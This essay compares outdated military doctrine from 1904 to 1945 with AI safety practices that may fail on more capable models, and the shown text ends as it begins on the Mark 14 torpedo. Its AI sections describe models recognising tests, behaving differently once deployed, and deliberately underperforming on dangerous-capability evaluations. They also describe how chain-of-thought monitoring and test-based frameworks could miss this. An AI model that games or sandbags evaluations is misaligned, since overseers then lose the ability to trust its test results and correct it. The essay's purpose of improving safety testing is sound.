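# Why safety practices built for one generation of AI may fail on the next: evidence from military doctrine and AI development

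## What military doctrine and AI safety practice have in common

A military doctrine is an armed force's shared, taught account of how it will fight, and it shapes the force's training, equipment and plans. In artificial intelligence (AI), a safety practice is an established way of training, testing, monitoring or governing AI models to prevent them from causing harm. Both rest mostly on experience. An army draws its doctrine from past wars and exercises and uses it in the next war. An AI developer develops its safety practices on one model generation (a set of models that appear at about the same time and have similar abilities) and applies them to the next, which is clearly more capable. Historians and political scientists have long studied how doctrines go out of date between wars, but the comparable record in AI covers only a few years.

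### Why armed forces write doctrine

*Technology and Military Doctrine* (Holley, 2004) defines doctrine as whatever an armed force officially approves for teaching about how to carry out a military objective. Strategy determines what that objective is. Most doctrine is based on what has usually worked in combat, tests or manoeuvres. Its writers extrapolate only where they have little experience, as with nuclear weapons. Officers still have to use judgement when applying doctrine.

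Holley became interested in the subject in early 1943, when he was a sergeant teaching aerial gunnery in the US Army Air Forces. Operational researchers, who study military methods with data, showed that he and his fellow instructors were teaching faulty gunnery. More drill would only have made their pupils learn the fault more thoroughly. On a larger scale, this problem is doctrinal failure, meaning a defeat or heavy loss caused by following a doctrine as intended rather than by carrying it out badly.

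Political scientists who treat armies as organisations explain doctrine as a way to manage uncertainty. Every large organisation tries to reduce uncertainty, for instance with written routines and dependable suppliers, but an armed force faces far more of it than most. It exists to fight wars, in which another organisation tries to destroy it, but spends nearly all its time at peace. Battlefield reports arrive late, and the enemy tries to make them false. Simple movements become difficult when thousands of frightened people have to make them while transporting fuel and explosives. Doctrine gives units that have lost contact with their commanders a common way to act, and gives soldiers who have never seen combat practised routines to rely on in the first hours.

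Military doctrine also has uses outside battle. It sets priorities for preparation, and because it is hard to hide, allies and enemies can read a state's intentions from it. Governments and taxpayers can use it to see what they are paying for. It also gives soldiers a picture of their work that makes the risks seem worthwhile.

These uses can conflict. Troops need a simple, stable doctrine, but a stable doctrine is slow to change. Doctrine also has to fit the soldiers' idea of themselves. In the late 1970s General William DePuy tried to turn the US Army from counterinsurgency in Vietnam to tank warfare in Central Europe. Even officers who agreed that the Army had to reform disliked his doctrine, which focused on destroying enemy vehicles with tanks and missiles and included little about manoeuvre. Some of their objections may have been sound, but they also disliked the doctrine partly because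 it did not feel like war to them.

### Howard's problem: no test until the war comes

An army at peace has no reliable way to find out whether its doctrine works. A large corps may have 90,000 people, and few countries have the land or the money to exercise one realistically. Realistic training also kills people. No exercise reproduces a clever enemy who is trying to win. The British historian Michael Howard compared the soldier to a surgeon who spends twenty or thirty years reading books and practising on rubber dummies, then goes back to operating on live patients (cited in Murray, 2002, *Two Lectures*).

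In a 1974 passage quoted in *Anticipating Contemporary War* (Echevarria, 2011), Howard was inclined to say that whatever doctrine the armed forces have is wrong, and that this does not matter. He thought what mattered was "their capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives". He added, in a part that quotations often omit, that the task of military science in peacetime is to keep the doctrine from being too badly wrong. He therefore ranked quick correction above being right beforehand, but still thought the starting point mattered. An army whose doctrine is wrong enough may lose before it can correct it.

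Murray similarly argues that because leaders always get part of the next war wrong, they should aim to be less wrong than their opponent and then adapt faster. In *Williamson R. Murray, Military Adaptation in War*, a review of Murray's later book, Bryson (2012) explains the distinction between innovation and adaptation that is central to Murray's work. Innovation is a major change in how a force fights, often made in peacetime, while adaptation is adjustment under the pressure of events, which for an army means in battle.

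Quick adaptation is rare. Murray (2009), in *Military Adaptation in War*, finds that nearly all armed forces form a picture of future war that differs from the war they meet. Most try to impose the old picture on the new war, and change only after great losses. One cause is discipline, which holds units together under fire but also teaches subordinates not to question their superiors' beliefs. Murray also finds that the forces that judged their peacetime exercises most honestly adapted faster in war. If he is right, organizations that neglect preparation can't count on correcting their mistakes quickly later, because both depend on the same habits of mind.

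Ryan and Murray disagree about the familiar saying that armies prepare to fight the last war. Ryan, in *Winning The Adaptation Battle*, leans towards accepting it. He thinks people quote Howard so often because armed forces at peace really do get stuck reinforcing old lessons. Murray thinks the saying is largely wrong, because most armed forces hardly study the last war and those that do pick out what suits opinions they already hold. He counts only two major efforts to examine the lessons of the First World War. In the German one, General Hans von Seeckt set up 57 committees and told them to ask, among other things, which situations nobody had considered before the war and which new problems still had no solution. An AI developer with test results from earlier models faces the same choice between relying less on old lessons, as Ryan's view suggests, and examining them more honestly, as Murray's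 does.

### How developers make an AI model safe

The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Five safety practices come up throughout the literature, and developers use them together.

Alignment training aims to make a model act as its developers and users intend. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then uses those predictions as a reward in further training, which makes highly rated answers more likely. RLHF relies on the assumptions that people can tell good answers from bad ones and that a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in new situations.

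*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of AI safety evaluation methods, distinguishes two main kinds of test, those of what a model can do when testers push it to its limits and those of what it tends to do by default. A dangerous-capability evaluation is the first kind, and tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as help to make a weapon. Testers supply tools and supporting software, and sometimes extra training, to get the best performance they can. If the model still fails, the developer can make an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing. This assumes that the testers have drawn out everything the model is capable of.

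In behaviour tests, which Grey and Segerie call propensity evaluations, evaluators put a model in situations where it could deceive someone or gather power, and record what it does. These tests rely on the model behaving the same way in real use.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and they read it, usually with another model's help, for signs that something is going wrong. The method assumes that whatever matters in the model's reasoning appears in the text.

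Finally, a safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangers to test for and what to do when a model reaches a threshold. Grey and Segerie describe Anthropic's framework as it stood in 2025. It used a series of AI Safety Levels, modeled on the containment levels of biological laboratories, with stricter tests and protections at each level. A framework depends on tests to give warning before the danger arrives, with enough time to act, so any weakness in the tests is also a weakness in the framework. Like a doctrine, a framework also has outside readers, as governments and the public use it to learn what the developer is prepared to do.

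### Four ways a practice goes out of date

The central claim is that each of these practices suits particular conditions, and that greater capability changes those conditions. A developer can then follow a practice exactly as before and get a worse result, much as a military force can with outdated doctrine. Holley writes that when an enemy introduces a new and highly effective weapon, past experience may no longer be an adequate guide, and the force has to revise its doctrine. This revision tends to come late. Holley borrows an explanation from the American admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, who observed that one or two people can improve a weapon, but a change in tactics has to overcome the inertia of a whole profession. In AI, the change comes from the model itself, which the practice is meant to keep safe. A new model can make a practice fail in four ways.

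The test may become too easy. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days, appeared in late 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to remain difficult for AI for at least several years. Grey and Segerie report that OpenAI's o3 model reached 25.2% a couple of months later. They see the jump as another sign that every benchmark is heading for saturation, the point at which models score so high that the test no longer shows how capable they are. FrontierMath is not a safety test, but a safety test can also become saturated. The developer can then no longer use it to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and does not learn how far that ability extends. This argument was always the weaker half of the evidence because, as Grey and Segerie point out, a test can prove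 that an ability is present but can never quite prove that it is absent.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. It might then behave well in tests and differently afterwards, or score low on purpose. Grey and Segerie cite research in which researchers deliberately made models underperform on tests for dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on general benchmarks. This shows that selective failure is possible, but not how often it would arise unprompted. Such behaviour is harder to detect than saturation, which is visible in the scores, because a model that recognises a test can produce scores that look normal.

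Trained behaviour may not carry over to new situations. As models become more capable, people give them different work. A model that once answered questions in a chat window may now spend hours in a company's files and email, where its training offers few close examples. The US Army had a similar problem in Iraq in 2003. It had trained for large battles against a regular army, and *The Past as Future* (Terriff, 2014) describes its surprise when irregular fighters attacked from ordinary vehicles with mounted machine guns. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's V Corps, called the enemy "a bit different than the one we war-gamed against". The Army still reached Baghdad, but it then faced more serious trouble from an insurgency for which it had neither doctrine nor training, and it struggled to adapt until 2006. Yet many writers in the 1990s had expected more irregular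 warfare, and the US Marine Corps had begun preparing for it.

People may also no longer be able to judge a model's output. Anyone can check a summary of a short letter, but few people can check a long proof or a very large program, and a tired or hurried rater may reward the answer that looks right. In military terms, the rating is a measure of effectiveness, the quantity an organisation watches to judge whether its method is working. Ratings can keep rising after they have stopped tracking quality, and no one could tell this from the ratings alone. Any test that people grade by hand has the same problem.

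These problems can compound one another. Grey and Segerie warn that abilities that seem manageable when testers measure them separately, such as recognizing a test and deceiving people, can be much more dangerous together. A developer could therefore pass a model on each ability and still miss the danger of the combination.

All this supports the claim that a practice may fail on the next generation, not that it will, because some doctrines last. *Lessons from the Past*, an Association of the United States Army (AUSA) essay, traces how the Army spent 13 years after Vietnam getting its main doctrine "right enough". Manuals in 1976 and 1982 fell short, but the 1986 version, called AirLand Battle, held up well in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army's own study of that war gave much of the credit to the manual's style, because it set out a way of thinking about war with few rigid rules and was not tied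 to the equipment of the day.

AUSA finds that verdict too generous. AirLand Battle assumed that a friendly government would look after its own population and rebuild its own country while American forces drove out an invader. That was true in Kuwait, but the planners of the 1989 invasion of Panama had already had to deal with much that the doctrine left out. The doctrine lasted partly because the Gulf War resembled the war it was written for. A safety practice can likewise last through several model generations if its assumptions stay true. For example, a restriction on which files a model can open does not depend on anyone's ability to judge the model's answers, but it does depend on the model not finding a way around it.

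## 1904 to 1940: armies that saw the evidence and kept their plans

A doctrine works as long as its assumptions hold, and an army at peace can sometimes check them by watching other countries fight. European armies could do this in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905, and again in Poland in 1939. Trained officers reported on both wars in detail, but their armies used the reports very differently, and some later suffered heavy losses even though they already had the evidence.

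### What the observers reported from Manchuria

Russia and Japan fought the war of 1904 to 1905 with machine guns, barbed wire and modern artillery. The fighting slowed into sieges, first of Port Arthur and then of the Russian army at Liaoyang and Mukden. Every great power sent observers. Towle writes in *Aspects of the Russo Japanese War* that no other foreign war has received so much attention from the British armed forces. The French general staff sent its observers questions and turned their reports into a collection of lessons in 16 parts.

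Most of these armies expected to win the next war by attacking. Jouko's *Tulta päin!*, a Finnish study of French military thought before 1914, traces how the idea that better morale could make up for weaker equipment became doctrine and entered French war plans.

Much of what the observers wrote counted against this. British officers with both armies reported that the infantry had spread out under fire. The Japanese broke into Port Arthur by smashing its defences with heavy artillery, and forced the Russians out of Liaoyang and Mukden by marching round them. John J. Pershing, an American observer who later commanded his country's army in France, thought officers could no longer rush ahead of the firing line waving their hats. A Modern War Institute essay revisiting a 2006 study by the historian and retired British general Jonathan Bailey quotes the French conclusion that even brave troops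 willing to accept any losses could hardly break through a front with powerful weapons and field defences. A HistoryNet article therefore calls it laughable to say the generals of 1914 had failed to note the lessons.

The British army noted the evidence from the Russo-Japanese War but explained much of it away. Cavalry on both sides had mostly dismounted and fought with carbines, and most British military observers put this down to poor cavalry or unsuitable ground. Conservative officers in Britain credited the Japanese victory to immense courage and turning movements, and rejected the idea that infantry needed open formations to survive machine guns. Towle finds that their view gradually won, so British tactics became more conservative as the war receded. Even after watching the fighting, Lieutenant General Sir Ian Hamilton wrote that a country's best defence was "an army formed, trained,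 inspired by the idea of attack" (quoted in The Diplomat's *Siege of Port Arthur*, 2014). Sir Montagu Gerard, who in Towle's judgement foresaw far more than many of his colleagues, died during the campaign, and his reports were not printed.

The evidence was less clear then than it looks now, because the attacking side had won. Bailey argues that Japanese attacks succeeded only where Russian morale collapsed. One observer could conclude that the defence had become very strong, and another that a determined enough attacker would always overcome it.

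Someone who read the evidence selectively could also turn out to be right. Pakenham, an observer with the Japanese fleet, reported that naval gunfire became more accurate when each gun crew aimed separately. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who wanted central control of the guns on his new battleship, the *Dreadnought*, ignored that finding and used only Pakenham's evidence that fleets would fight at long range. The First World War proved him right about central control. Fisher and the cavalry officers had picked their evidence in much the same way, and no one could tell from reports of someone else's war which of them had picked well. Before 1914, only realistic trials might have shown which had.

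The harm from keeping old plans is easy to see in the British artillery. After Manchuria, younger officers wanted the army to adopt indirect fire, in which guns shoot from behind cover at targets their crews cannot see. Senior officers thought this less honourable, and Colonel John Headlam played a key part in blocking it. At Le Cateau on 26 August 1914, Headlam placed five brigades of guns in exposed positions within 200 metres of the infantry's front line. Two battery commanders moved their guns to cover, and he ordered them back. The British lost the battle after eight hours of bombardment. Headlam helped modernise the army's artillery methods in 1915. He also wrote the history of the Royal Artillery for those years, in which he said of indirect fire only that it had been impractical before 1914.

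*French infantry tactics in the Maginot Line advance posts* (Passmore, 2026) recounts that some French officers had cited the fighting in Manchuria to argue that small groups should use the ground for cover under their own leaders. The high command refused because it thought an all-out offensive needed officers who kept their men concentrated. Between 20 and 23 August 1914, the Germans defeated five French armies in turn. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914* puts French casualties at 200,000 and says the high command at first blamed the soldiers and their field commanders.

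Sanders (2026) takes the opposite view and treats August 1914 as a plain case of doctrinal failure. He writes that some of the best minds in the French army had developed the doctrine and that the soldiers carried it out splendidly, but that it was exactly the wrong one. Michael Howard was less sure, and thought that the worst losses of the war came from inefficiency, inexperience and the difficulty of combining fire and movement on such a scale. The French units' mass attacks without reconnaissance or artillery support do look like bad execution, but it seems hard to excuse the doctrine, because ranking spirit above firepower made such attacks likely.

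### How the German army rewrote its defence in seven months

The German army had also entered the war with a strong preference for attack. Lupfer (1981), in *The Dynamics of Doctrine*, quotes Crown Prince Wilhelm's admission that peacetime training had neglected defence as foreign to the German spirit. When the western front settled into trenches, German commanders tried to hold every metre. At the Somme in 1916, General Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of staff, kept packing men into the front line, well within range of the British guns. The high command dismissed some officers who failed to retake a lost trench.

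The Germans already had a better idea available. In 1915 they had captured a French document that described a thin line of outposts with strongpoints and reserves behind it. Some staff officers wanted to copy this layout, but Falkenhayn did not encourage them. The army changed its approach only after Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg replaced him in August 1916. Hindenburg's deputy, Erich Ludendorff, dominated the conduct of the war.

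Ludendorff had won his reputation against Russia but did not assume that his eastern methods would work in the west. He began by touring front-line units and told their chiefs of staff that he did not want "a favorable report made to order". Hermann von Kuhl, the chief of staff of one army group, sent staff officers to watch battles and had them fill in questionnaires afterwards. He also invited front-line officers to his headquarters. They were reluctant to talk at first but then told him a good deal.

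The high command opened the revision with a meeting at Cambrai on 8 September 1916 and circulated its main lessons on 25 September. The units' reports often contradicted one another, and the operations section, with only about a dozen officers, took until December to decide what the whole army should do. On 1 December the high command issued *The Principles of Command in the Defensive Battle in Position Warfare*. Ludendorff credited the text to Colonel Max Bauer and Captain Hermann Geyer.

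Under the new doctrine, the defender was supposed to wear the attacker out while saving his own strength, and no longer had to hold ground at all costs. He arranged his forces in three zones. A few men held an outpost zone 500 to 1,000 metres deep. Behind it was a battle zone of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 metres, with machine guns hidden where possible on slopes facing away from the enemy, and behind that a rearward zone with reserves. Attackers who got through the outposts moved away from their own artillery and its telephone lines and into increasingly strong opposition. Fresh German units then counterattacked before the attackers could organise themselves. Because there was little time to do this, the forward battalion commander could act without asking permission, and he took charge of any unit that entered his sector, whatever its commander's rank.

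Some commanders did not follow the doctrine after it was published. When the French attacked near Verdun two weeks later, two German generals who had kept their reserves too far back lost their commands. But Ludendorff allowed reasoned criticism. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, the army's leading expert on defence, thought the *Principles* gave forward troops too much freedom to fall back, and Ludendorff printed his views as part of an official training directive. In February and March 1917 the high command opened schools for senior commanders and staff officers, where local units tried out the ideas and instructors took the students' comments seriously.

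The doctrine's first test went badly. On 9 April 1917 the British attacked near Arras after firing about 2.7 million shells. They made their most damaging gains against the German Sixth Army, whose 73-year-old commander had applied the doctrine half-heartedly. Ludendorff telephoned officers who had been in the fighting and concluded that the principles were sound but that the army had misapplied them. The French high command had said much the same of its own doctrine in August 1914, but Ludendorff had asked the people involved, and he soon had a second trial to judge by. He sent Lossberg to reorganise the sector. When the British attacked again on 14 April, some of their lead units lost two-thirds of their strength and were back at their starting line within two and a half hours.

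The Germans kept revising their defensive plans. In October 1917 they put more men in the forward line to stop shallow British attacks, but their casualties rose, so they went back to a thin line.

A recent success misled the French general Robert Nivelle. In late 1916 he retook ground at Verdun with limited attacks in which small groups of infantry followed a moving curtain of shells. In December he became commander-in-chief and planned to do the same on a much larger scale. "We have the formula," he said. In training, his subordinates competed to set the fastest curtain and came to treat its speed as a measure of effectiveness, although nobody had established that infantry could keep up with it in battle. The high command ignored reports of a new German defence, and Nivelle kept to his plan even after learning that the Germans had captured it. When the attack came on 16 April 1917, the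 curtain of shells left the infantry behind and German machine guns opened fire from all sides. Morale then collapsed, which led to mutinies.

Both sides had access to new ideas. In 1915 a French captain, André Laffargue, wrote a pamphlet on how infantry could push past strongpoints and leave them for later waves. The French army distributed it for information only. The Germans captured a copy in 1916, translated it at once and issued it to their units. Historians disagree about how much it influenced the Germans. Murray thinks it mattered, while Bruce Gudmundsson gives it little weight.

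Lupfer calls his conclusions tentative, and the German record has clear limits. The army changed its doctrine only after two years of trench warfare and a change of leadership, and Ludendorff showed little interest in tanks. In March 1918, using a new attack doctrine, the army took about 140 square miles in a day, while the British and French had taken 98 in 140 days on the Somme. But it never achieved the strategic breakthrough it needed, and Germany lost the war even though its army had become very good at revising its tactics.

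### Methodical battle and the tempo it assumed

The French based their doctrine for the next war on the battles they had won in 1918. German assault units had exhausted themselves against French defences in depth, and competent, ordinary French units had then secured the victory. The high command concluded that firepower and firm control mattered more than daring. Its provisional instruction of 1921 set out what writers later called "methodical battle".

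In attack, the artillery was to conquer ground and the infantry, with tanks in support, was to occupy it, in short bounds and under orders from above. In defence, the army would hold a continuous front. If the enemy broke in, reserves would seal off the gap before anyone counterattacked. The historian Julian Jackson, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, explains that modern firepower gave the defender an immense advantage, so an attacker first had to prepare meticulously and mass a great deal of material. Above all, the army wanted to avoid improvised battles between forces on the move.

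All this took time, because reports had to reach the commander, orders had to come back, and guns and shells had to move forward before the next advance. A defender trying to seal off a gap also needed the enemy to pause. The doctrine therefore worked best against an opponent who fought at a similar pace.

Short military service strengthened the case for tight control. In the late 1920s France cut its conscripts' service to one year, followed by reserve duty until age 48. Passmore describes how the infantry regulations of 1929 warned small units against initiative. In 1925, five of the eight senior corps commanders the army consulted had said that reserve sergeants could not lead a combat group, the small team built around a light machine gun. The army kept the groups but forbade them to improvise. Planners also preferred large forts on the German border, partly because they feared that men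 in scattered blockhouses would fight out of their officers' sight.

Kier's *Imagining War* argues that an army's own culture determines how it responds to limits such as the length of service, and rejects the claim that the lessons of the First World War explain the defensive doctrines that followed it. Events in the 1930s give her some support. Many senior officers told General Maxime Weygand, the army's designated wartime commander, that they found the rules too rigid. Parliament restored two-year service in 1935, which weakened one reason for tight control. The army's new instruction of 1936 gave more room to initiative and manoeuvre, but it kept the core of the methodical doctrine and much of the control. The high command still had some reason for caution, because men who had trained for only one year would stay in the reserves for decades.

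In May 1940 the Germans moved faster than the French had planned for. *The Sedan sector in detail*, an unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare, reports that German troops crossed the river Meuse at Houx before midnight on 12 May. The French corps commander there heard nothing until seven the next morning, and his superior, General Corap, did not know how serious the situation was until the evening. German commanders stayed close to the fighting, while General Huntziger directed his army from about 45 kilometres back. A second article on Weapons and Warfare adds that French platoons had fewer machine guns than German platoons because French doctrine relied on artillery and tanks for most of the destruction. The infantry was at a severe disadvantage when the pace of the fighting left it without that support. German armour then drove to the Channel and cut off the Allied armies that had advanced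 into Belgium.

Historians still disagree about how far the doctrine was to blame. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, notes that each side had about 2,400 tanks on the western front, and argues that the French lost because they did not recognise what mechanised forces could do and so failed to mass their armour. According to History of War's review, his later book traces this to an expectation that any new war would resemble the last phase of the old one. Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, disagrees with Kier on this point and thinks that France and Britain had adequate doctrines but carried them out poorly. Don Alexander, quoted in Intersec (2024), blames a mistaken strategy rather than outdated tactics.

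The best evidence in the French army's defence comes from Gembloux in Belgium, where French and German forces met in mid-May 1940. Jeffery Gunsburg considers the battle a legitimate test of whether the French army could withstand the German method. The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* counts it as a French tactical victory, which the army could not exploit because the Germans had already broken through at Sedan. Passmore also warns against judging all French tactics by the fighting on the Meuse. During the patrol fighting on the frontier from September 1939, the army began to accept elite units and to give small groups more freedom. He estimates that at least 1,385 Frenchmen died in that fighting.

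These accounts are more compatible than their authors suggest. Methodical battle could work where the French had a front to hold and artillery to support it. French strategy left the Meuse exposed to a faster opponent, and there the doctrine made recovery very slow. Murray cautions that historians who work back from an event such as this breakthrough find causes easily and tend to leave out accident and uncertainty. 1940 is therefore a less clear example of doctrinal failure than August 1914.

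### Two readings of the Polish campaign

In September 1939, eight months before the Meuse, Germany destroyed a Polish army of about a million men within weeks. Although a victory on that scale gave it little reason to look for faults, the German high command asked every unit for a critical report within a week of the end of the fighting. Murray studied these reports and found that the higher the headquarters, the less satisfied its commander was. Officers do not appear to have feared that honest criticism of their own units would harm their careers.

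The review of the First World War under General von Seeckt had made honest reporting a habit in the army, which had already examined its unopposed march into Austria in 1938 and found serious weaknesses at every level. In Poland, on 9 September 1939, General Heinz Guderian found his leading companies relieving one another as if on a parade ground, while nobody knew where the enemy was or was trying to find out.

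By mid-October the high command had its preliminary findings. It judged that the campaign had confirmed its tactical principles, but it was unhappy with how the troops had applied them:

- Leaders needed to command from the front.
- Front-line commanders had exaggerated their losses and the enemy's strength.
- Reconnaissance was poor, and infantry often lacked support from artillery and heavy weapons.
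- Troops that stopped attacking tended to form a single line, although the doctrine called for defence in depth.
- Units had grown careless about camouflage because the German air force controlled the sky, a habit that could be disastrous against Britain or France.

The army then built its winter training around these faults. It replaced most of the staff of its infantry school with men who had recently been in action, and required reports on the training courses. The 208th Infantry Division trained for up to 16 hours a day, six or seven days a week. The army also turned its light divisions, a mix of motorised and cavalry units that had done badly in Poland, into armoured divisions. Hitler had wanted to attack in the west that autumn, against the advice of generals who had read the reports. Luck helped a great deal, because bad weather gave the army more than six months to prepare.

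French observers in Poland had sent warnings too. According to Murray, the French high command seems to have dismissed them and attributed the speed of the German victory largely to Polish incompetence. This reading had some basis, since German officers also described the Poles as a weak and disorganised opponent. But the Germans concluded that their own faults would do them more harm against a stronger enemy, while the French concluded that the campaign was little guide to a war against France. When a model passes its tests easily, AI developers can likewise take the result as reassurance or ask which faults a harder test would have exposed.

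The German review, however, covered only tactics and training, not whether Germany could win the war it had started. Murray argues that the army learned well about tactics but failed to learn about strategy, so its early victories only led to a greater defeat. Passmore cites another reason for caution about the army's reputation. The historian Marco Sigg has found that German commanders' freedom to use their own judgement, which later writers admired as doctrine, often served as cover for disobedience by generals such as Guderian.

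### Britain's late review and the US Navy's exercises

Britain had won the First World War but did not formally examine it until 1932, when it set up the Kirke Committee. The findings upset Field Marshal Sir Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, the head of the army, who had the report rewritten to greatly weaken its criticisms of the army's performance. Many officers who read the rewritten report missed the most important criticisms, so the people who had to train the next army could not use them.

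The US Navy went further in testing its ideas before a war. Between 1923 and 1940 it held 21 large exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems, in which part of the fleet played an opponent that was free to make its own plans. A commander who relied on a doubtful idea could therefore lose to a colleague who had spotted the weakness. From the early 1920s, officers at the Naval War College also played out a Pacific war against Japan, with some of them taking the Japanese side. Murray credits these games with a doctrine for aircraft carriers that the Navy developed before it had any in operation.

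The Navy did this with very little money, since serious rearmament began only in 1938. Murray concludes that education, experiment and leadership mattered more than technology or budgets. Despite the exercises, both the Navy and the Army underestimated their opponents when war came, sometimes with disastrous results.

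## 1939 to 1945: weapons and tests that had never met real conditions

Between the wars, the US Navy held mock battles at sea that its commanders could lose, but before 1941 it had hardly ever fired its main submarine torpedo with a live warhead. Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had never established whether its crews could find a target at night in a blacked-out country. Both services had ways of checking their results, but those checks were faulty.

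### How the RAF came to believe its crews

Bomber Command, the RAF force meant to attack Germany, had planned to fly mainly by day. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, traces its shift to night bombing. Before the war, the RAF hoped that day bombers would miss by no more than 300 yards on average, and expected little from night attacks on small targets. German fighters then shot down too many bombers on daylight raids, and by April 1940 most of the force had switched to flying at night. Planners kept the 300-yard figure and applied it to moonlit nights. Webster and Frankland found no experiment that supported this. In peacetime, crews had practised night bombing on ranges where the targets were lit.

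Almost all the evidence of success came from the crews themselves. On 7 October 1940, the crews of 33 of the 42 aircraft sent to Berlin reported completing their attack. They described bombs falling across power stations and railway yards, and fires visible from 100 miles away. Intelligence reports from Germany seemed to support these accounts. One report that same week estimated that bombing had affected about 25% of German productive capacity.

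The crews' mistakes were understandable. They estimated their position from their speed, their course and a wind forecast, and searchlights dazzled them when they arrived. Air Vice-Marshal Coningham, who commanded a bomber group, knew of crews who had flown up to 100 miles off course and still felt sure they had bombed the target through a gap in the clouds.

The command's oil adviser, D. A. C. Dewdney, had few photographs of the German oil plants, so he calculated the damage to them. He assumed that a 500-pound bomb destroyed everything within 25 yards and that bombs fell an average of 300 yards from the aiming point. He used these figures to estimate the destruction from the weight of bombs dropped, and in September 1940 he judged the results satisfactory. He wrote that a target "must have suffered damage in proportion to the weight of bombs", however little a photograph showed. The command's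 measure of effectiveness, a concept central to the political scientist Stephen Rosen's later account of wartime change, was by then little more than a record of the weight of bombs it had dropped.

Some of the reports contradicted one another. On 7 November 1940 three groups attacked the Krupp works at Essen in turn. Crews from the first described a huge blaze, with one building white-hot, but most of the later crews saw very little. The only photograph mentioned in the inquiry showed some woods, and the group whose aircraft took it described the photograph as "not operationally important".

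Better photographs arrived in December, when the RAF began sending fast Spitfires to record the damage by day. Crews had reported leaving the centre of Mannheim in flames, but the pictures showed bombs scattered widely. At Gelsenkirchen, 196 aircraft had supposedly dropped 260 tons of bombs on two oil plants. The photographs showed no major damage to either plant and few craters nearby. The interpreters reported this on 28 December. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, still told the chiefs of staff in a memorandum dated the next day that half the bombers would find and hit such targets.

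The Air Ministry only partly corrected its assumption. In April 1941 its planners doubled the expected error in perfect conditions to 600 yards, relying largely on a raid against an aircraft factory at Bremen. Even on that clear, moonlit night, only 40 of the 132 bombs aimed at the factory had landed on it or within about 600 yards of it. Based on the new figure, the ministry ordered a campaign against German railway centres in July.

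### The Butt Report

The decisive check came from outside the RAF. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had doubts about the bombing and asked David Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to investigate. In the first half of August 1941, Butt examined 633 photographs that night bombers had taken on more than 500 flights in June and July. He compared the place shown in each photograph with the position the navigator had calculated at the time, and also read the operational summaries.

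His test was generous. He counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target, an area of more than 75 square miles. Even so, only about a third of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked had managed it, and the share varied greatly with the place and the light:

| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
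| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

These shares leave out the crews who admitted they had not attacked. Webster and Frankland apply the findings to the whole period, in which the command sent out 6,103 aircraft and 4,065 claimed to have attacked. That puts only about 1,200 within five miles of the target, or one in five of those sent. For the Ruhr, the share was about seven in a hundred.

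Butt admitted that a banking aircraft or a late flare could make a photograph misleading, and that crews had taken nearly half the pictures when they were not bombing. Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, did not think that such poor accuracy could have produced the damage "known to have been achieved", although much of what he knew about the damage came from crews and intelligence reports. Air Vice-Marshal Carr argued that a crew might have hit its target without photographing it. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby pointed to bad weather and the small sample, about a tenth of all flights. He also suspected that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, though Sir Arthur Harris, Peirse's successor, later thought they gave them to their best crews.

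Some of these were fair points about the exact figures, but the old claims would still have been wrong even if the figures were modestly biased. A force that usually missed by a few hundred yards would have put nearly every aircraft inside a five-mile circle. Cherwell wrote to Churchill that the figures, however inaccurate, were striking enough to show how badly navigation needed to improve. Portal suspected that they were very inaccurate but accepted the conclusion.

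The RAF had another reason to avoid discussing its bombing accuracy. Because its bombing was inaccurate, it needed a very large force, but ministers might refuse to build one if they learned how inaccurate it was. Webster and Frankland think this may explain why the Air Staff continued precision attacks for longer than it thought worthwhile. Peirse had estimated in October 1940 that only one in three of the aircraft he sent on shorter raids, and one in five on longer ones, attacked the main target.

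The report changed how the command checked its work. In January 1941 its squadrons had only 22 of the 168 night cameras they were officially allowed. At the end of August the command agreed to take as many simple cameras as it could get. One group headquarters still objected that crews would go back to seeing the camera as an "official spy", but on 19 September the command ruled that the first purpose of night photography was to confirm where the aircraft had been. It also enlarged its operational research section, and work on navigation aids became more urgent. These changes didn't help immediately, and on 1 October aircraft bound for Karlsruhe and Stuttgart turned up over more than two dozen other places. Gee, a new radio navigation aid, came into general use only in the spring of 1942, and a special force to find targets for the other bombers followed that August.

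The report also hastened a change of aim that had already begun. Crews who could not find a railway yard might still find a city, so the Air Staff gave up most precision attacks and planned to destroy 43 German towns, with some 15 million inhabitants. Portal told Churchill that 4,000 bombers could break Germany in six months. His staff had based the estimate on the damage to British towns, above all Coventry, and assumed, again without testing it, that six raids on that scale would put a town beyond recovery. Churchill answered that the effects of bombing, "both physical and moral, are greatly exaggerated", and that the raids on Britain had strengthened its people. Accurate measurement had shown that the RAF's method did not work, and the RAF responded partly by improving the method and partly by choosing targets that were easier to hit.

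### A torpedo too expensive to test

American submarines went to war in December 1941 with the Mark 14, a fast torpedo with a secret exploder. The exploder was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the keel, where warships had little protection. If the torpedo struck the hull, a second, mechanical device was supposed to set off the warhead.

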